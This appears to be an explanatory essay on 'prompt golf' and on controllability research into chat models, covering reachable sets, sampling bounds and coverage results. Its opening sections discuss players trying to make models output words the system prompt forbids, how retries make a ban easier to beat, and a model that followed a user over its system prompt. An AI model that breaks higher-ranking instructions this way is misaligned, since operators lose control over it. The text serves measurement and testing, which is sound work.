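These failures are weak evidence about whether a model tends to follow instructions, because the model can't properly process the string it has to repeat. Anyone choosing targets for a game should first check that the model can copy each one. Adding or removing a space may change the result, since the tokenizer may then split the same letters into more familiar tokens.

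### When the system prompt forbids the target

In some holes, the system prompt forbids the word that the player needs the model to write. Developers commonly train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt ranks above the user's message. If the model writes the word, the player wins, but the model has broken the higher-ranking instruction.

A leaderboard that ranks models by golf score can easily put the model that follows instructions better in the lower position. Suppose two models play five holes, and the target of one hole is a word they have been told not to output. Model A produces all five targets, while model B produces four and withholds the forbidden word. Model A gets the better golf score, but a test of instruction following should give it four out of five and model B five out of five. Holes with a forbidden target need a separate score in which withholding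 the word counts as a pass.

The two kinds of instruction can also conflict when no one is trying to defeat the system prompt. In one ComplexIF task, the system prompt told the model that its knowledge of social media ended in early 2023 and that it should acknowledge this when asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave confident advice about that month, which satisfied the user's request but failed the system prompt's requirement. Xu and colleagues also mention IHEval, which tests whether models respect this ranking when instructions conflict.

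Retries also make a ban easier to beat. If a model obeys the ban 98% of the time, a player with 30 attempts has about a 45% chance of beating it at least once. An organiser who wants to measure the model should therefore report how many attempts broke the ban, not just whether anyone succeeded.

The organiser also needs to measure how often the model gives the banned word in ordinary use, by asking everyday questions to which that word is the obvious answer. Rana's model often gave a banned word simply because it was the natural answer, so some wins may owe little to the player. The test should include unrelated questions too, because a model that refuses everything would keep the ban perfectly but be useless. If a separate program removes the word from replies before players see them, the organiser has to score the original replies, or the result will reflect the filter instead of the model.

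## Controllability measured with ordinary prompts in dialogue

A player who wants only "42" but gets "Six times seven is 42." can reply "digits only". In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied how far this kind of correction can steer a model. They sent small chat models ordinary requests rather than searching for odd strings of tokens, and told the models what was wrong with each reply.

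### A conversation as a controlled process

Like Bhargava and colleagues, who defined reachable outputs for language models in 2023, they borrow from control theory. A conversation starts from a context x₀. The user sends messages u₀, u₁ and so on, and the model's reply at turn t is

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀),

where φ stands for the model. In other words, each reply can depend on everything written so far. A fixed rule h, the readout, turns the reply into a measured value yₜ = h(xₜ).

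In the paper's example, a user asks for a string of five characters. The model replies "A string". The user points out that this has eight characters and asks again, and the model replies "Cake", then "Cakes" after another correction. The readout is the reply's length, so the measured values are 8, 4 and 5. The reachable set at turn t contains every value that some sequence of allowed messages can produce at that turn.

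Producing any output with a given property is much easier than producing an exact string, as prompt golf requires. "Cakes" and "Hello" both count as five characters, and a model that can produce a two-character string may still fail to produce "42".

Some properties, such as formality scored from 0 to 1, vary continuously. Nobody can test every score, so the researchers use coarse-graining, which treats nearby values as the same outcome. Their tolerance for formality was 0.1, so a reply that scores 0.5 covers everything from 0.4 to 0.6. Five replies with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would cover the whole range.

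### What a run of misses proves

Cheng and colleagues estimate a chat model's reachable set from samples because nobody can work it out from the model's weights. They draw allowed messages at random, run the conversations and record the resulting values. All the values they observe are reachable, but the missing ones may be unreachable or just rare.

The calculation for perfect records on a leaderboard also works for misses. If 59 independent draws all miss an outcome, a tester can say with about 95% confidence that its probability is below 5%. Statisticians call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct". It is approximate because it doesn't cover outcomes rarer than a threshold p, here 5%, and probable because there is a small chance δ that the draws all missed a more common outcome by luck.

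With N possible outcomes, there are N chances to be unlucky. The probability of missing at least one outcome that is not rare is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ after m draws. Keeping this below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ / N) / log(1 − p).

The number of draws must also be at least N, because each draw produces only one outcome. For ten outcomes, with p and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 104 draws. It rises only to 149 for a hundred outcomes, but lowering p to 0.01 with ten outcomes raises it to 528. Looking for rarer outcomes therefore adds many more draws than telling more outcomes apart.

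The bound holds for any model, including commercial models whose weights are secret, as long as the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution with a finite number of outcomes. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. Over 200 repetitions, samples of 104 draws met the 95% target, though about 40 draws would have been enough. The paper's worked example on toxic language gives 2,204 draws, but the formula requires 5,073, so it is safer to use the formula than to copy the example.

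### From one context to most of them

A user may want an outcome to be reachable however the conversation begins. Cheng and colleagues call an outcome α-controllable if it is reachable from at least a fraction 1 − α of starting contexts. In their example, the four starting contexts are an empty one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey". If a model can produce each of the sentence lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 words from three of these contexts, all four lengths are controllable with α = 0.25.

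To estimate the controllable set, they draw k contexts, estimate the reachable set for each, and keep the outcomes that appear in all of them. The number of contexts must satisfy

k ≥ log(εδ₁) / log(1 − α),

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ₁ is the chance of exceeding that limit. The experiments used α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%, which led to 61 contexts. If each context's reachable set had only a 95% chance of being complete, all 61 would be complete just 4% of the time. The formality test therefore used 204 conversations per context instead of 104, or 12,444 for each model and type of prompt.

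The rule for keeping outcomes is stricter than the definition. In the example with four contexts, each length could be missing from a different context. All four lengths would still be controllable by the definition, but none would appear in every context, so the estimate would be empty. With 61 contexts, an outcome that is reachable from 95% of them has only about a 4% chance of being kept. This procedure can therefore leave out controllable outcomes, although the paper states that its estimate never does, and the resulting figures can make a model look less controllable than it is.

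### What the models could reach

Cheng and colleagues tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on four tasks. Another model wrote the starting contexts, which were everyday conversation openers unrelated to the tasks. The first request included five worked examples, and the user could then send corrections until the fifth turn. The table shows the share of outcomes that each model, using greedy decoding, reached from all 61 contexts by that turn.

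| Task | Conversations per context | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with a formality from 0 to 1 | 204 | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | 10 | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| A sentence with an average word length from 2 to 10 | 450 | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | 2 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Only three of the twelve results are 100%, which supports the paper's conclusion that models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. No model reached 100% on all four tasks. The word-length task is hard because people rarely write sentences whose words average nine or ten letters. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog."

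SmolLM3-3B's 0% on even and odd numbers is misleading, because the model usually gave the right kind of number. Under greedy decoding, the same request in the same context always produces the same conversation, so the researchers needed only one conversation per request in each context. If one context never produced an even number and another never produced an odd one, neither outcome would count toward the score, even if the other 120 conversations all succeeded.

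When the researchers switched from greedy decoding to sampling, all three models scored 100% on this task. This reversed the result for two of them, although Cheng and colleagues report that sampling left the broad pattern unchanged.

A model can have high coverage and still not do what the user asks. The researchers also tested image generators, and two of them could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced was almost unrelated to the level requested. An ordinary user would find such a model useless, but a prompt golfer could still use it, because a prompt that asks for the wrong thing wins if it produces the target.

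### Examples, corrections and size

On the formality task, when the first request contained no examples, coverage grew as the conversation went on, but no model covered the whole range even after five turns. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered more of the range after a single request with five examples than after five turns of corrections without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the corrections helped more.

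The examples may have supplied some of the outputs directly. They were short texts labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal, and in the conversations that the paper prints, Qwen3-4B mostly adapted the closest one. A model that copied all five unchanged would cover 80% of the range, if the scoring program agreed with the labels. In the string task, the examples had 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 characters, so copying them would cover 50%. Qwen3-4B also got 50%, though we can't tell from that result alone whether it copied. In prompt golf, a ban on the target's words would rule out any example that contained the target, and the examples would add hundreds of characters to the score.

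Corrections sometimes worked well. When a user asked Qwen3-4B for a text that was 25.65% formal, its first attempt scored 12.27%. The user reported the score and said the text was too informal, and the next attempt scored 25.24%. In another conversation, the user asked for 96.31%. The first four replies scored between 99.6% and 99.8%, and the fifth repeated the second word for word. All five were within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points), so this failure to adjust wouldn't have lowered the model's coverage. Across the experiment, models often overshot, becoming too formal after being told they were too informal, or the reverse.

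Cheng and colleagues prompted Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters without giving examples, and found that coverage generally rose with model size. The biggest gain came between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for formality and string length, and at 4 billion for word length. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

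The tests left out frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly*. The trend suggests they would cover more. But in the wording experiment by Zhan and colleagues, even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often missed an exact word count, so size probably doesn't solve the problem entirely.

### A wider theory of control

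In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) treat AI models as dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes step by step, and include conversations in this account. They distinguish four processes, each nested inside the next: combining information from different tokens, passing the result through the model's layers, writing a reply token by token, and exchanging messages with the outside world.

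Someone with access to the model can intervene in the inner processes. One method reads a property such as sentiment from the model's internal activity at each layer. If the reading falls outside a permitted range, the method makes the smallest change that brings it back. A player in a chat window can only add text:

cₙ₊₁ = cₙ + rₙ + uₙ,

where cₙ is the conversation so far, rₙ the model's reply, uₙ the player's next message, and the plus sign joins texts together. The player sees the replies but can't see or change the internal activity that produced them.

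For this outer process, Amo Alonso and Pavone use the same kind of sampling and coarse-graining as GenCtrl, but not its strict rule that an outcome must appear in every sampled context. Under that rule, a single difficult context can leave the estimate empty, so they keep any outcome that appears in at least a share 1 − λ of the sampled contexts. With λ = 0.1 and 61 contexts, an outcome has to appear in at least 55. An outcome reachable from 95% of contexts is then kept about 97% of the time, compared with 4% under the strict rule.

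The looser rule also passes more outcomes that should fail. An outcome reachable from only 85% of contexts passes about 17% of the time, compared with roughly once in 20,000 under the strict rule. Amo Alonso and Pavone nevertheless give the same formula for the number of contexts, although Cheng and colleagues proved that formula only for the strict rule. A tester who prefers the looser rule needs more contexts to keep these wrong passes as rare.

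Their example of a model that can't be fully controlled is Gemma3-4B on the formality task. Its progress stalls over five turns of corrections without examples, and the controllable set covers barely half the range. They credit this result to GenCtrl, and Amo Alonso is an author of both papers. The example is therefore a second account of the same experiment and adds no independent evidence.

Amo Alonso and Pavone also conclude that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can move the model's output into the rest of the range. GenCtrl's own results contradict this, because the same model covered the entire range when the first request included five examples, which Amo Alonso and Pavone's definition of an intervention explicitly allows.

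### Why searches succeed where requests fail

The difficulty of steering models in these dialogue tests seems to conflict with the search experiments by Bhargava and colleagues, in which prompts of ten tokens or fewer produced at least 85% of the 75 most likely next tokens.

The search looked for a string of tokens that would produce one particular token after one particular text, and it could use a different string each time. GenCtrl tested whether requests written to a fixed template would produce a whole range of outcomes from nearly every starting context. This invented example with even and odd numbers shows that both results can hold for the same model.

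| Starting context | Ordinary requests reach | Specially searched strings reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi there" | Even and odd | Even and odd |
| "Lovely weather today" | Even only | Even and odd |
| "What's for lunch?" | Odd only | Even and odd |
| All three contexts | Neither | Even and odd |

The search succeeds in all six cases. Ordinary requests succeed in four of the six, but they don't reach either outcome from every context, so coverage is 0%. If the tester allowed requests to fail in one context out of three, coverage would be 100%.

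Allowing more inputs never shrinks the reachable set, because every old input is still available. GenCtrl's figures therefore don't limit what a search over more prompts could find on the same models. A rule-maker in prompt golf who bans words restricts the inputs in the same way.

Bhargava and colleagues also used base models and checked only the next token, whereas GenCtrl used chat models and measured the whole reply, so the two experiments cannot be compared directly.

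### What "not reachable" means

In the formality test, users differed only in the number they requested. A template fixed the rest of the request and the wording of every correction. If 204 conversations from one context all miss a given outcome, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such conversations would reach it. Wording outside the template, such as "write like a judge", might still succeed.

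Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to new inputs, readouts or starting contexts. Amo Alonso and Pavone, however, describe such a certificate as holding "independent of any particular prompt distribution", and suggest that regulators could use certificates of this kind. The confusion may come from the term "distribution-free", which means that the formula works for any distribution the tester chooses. Each result still applies only to the distribution sampled.

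This matters in prompt golf because a winning prompt is often one that hardly anyone would think of. If 59 players chosen at random all fail to get "42", an organiser can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of players would succeed, but one of those few could still hold the record. To have a 95% chance of seeing a prompt that one player in a million would write, the organiser would need to sample about three million players. Sampling players would never turn up gibberish that nobody would type, though a search such as GCG might find it.

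The same applies to holes with a forbidden target. Sampling everyday messages can show how often ordinary users get the model to write MANGO, but not whether a determined player can.
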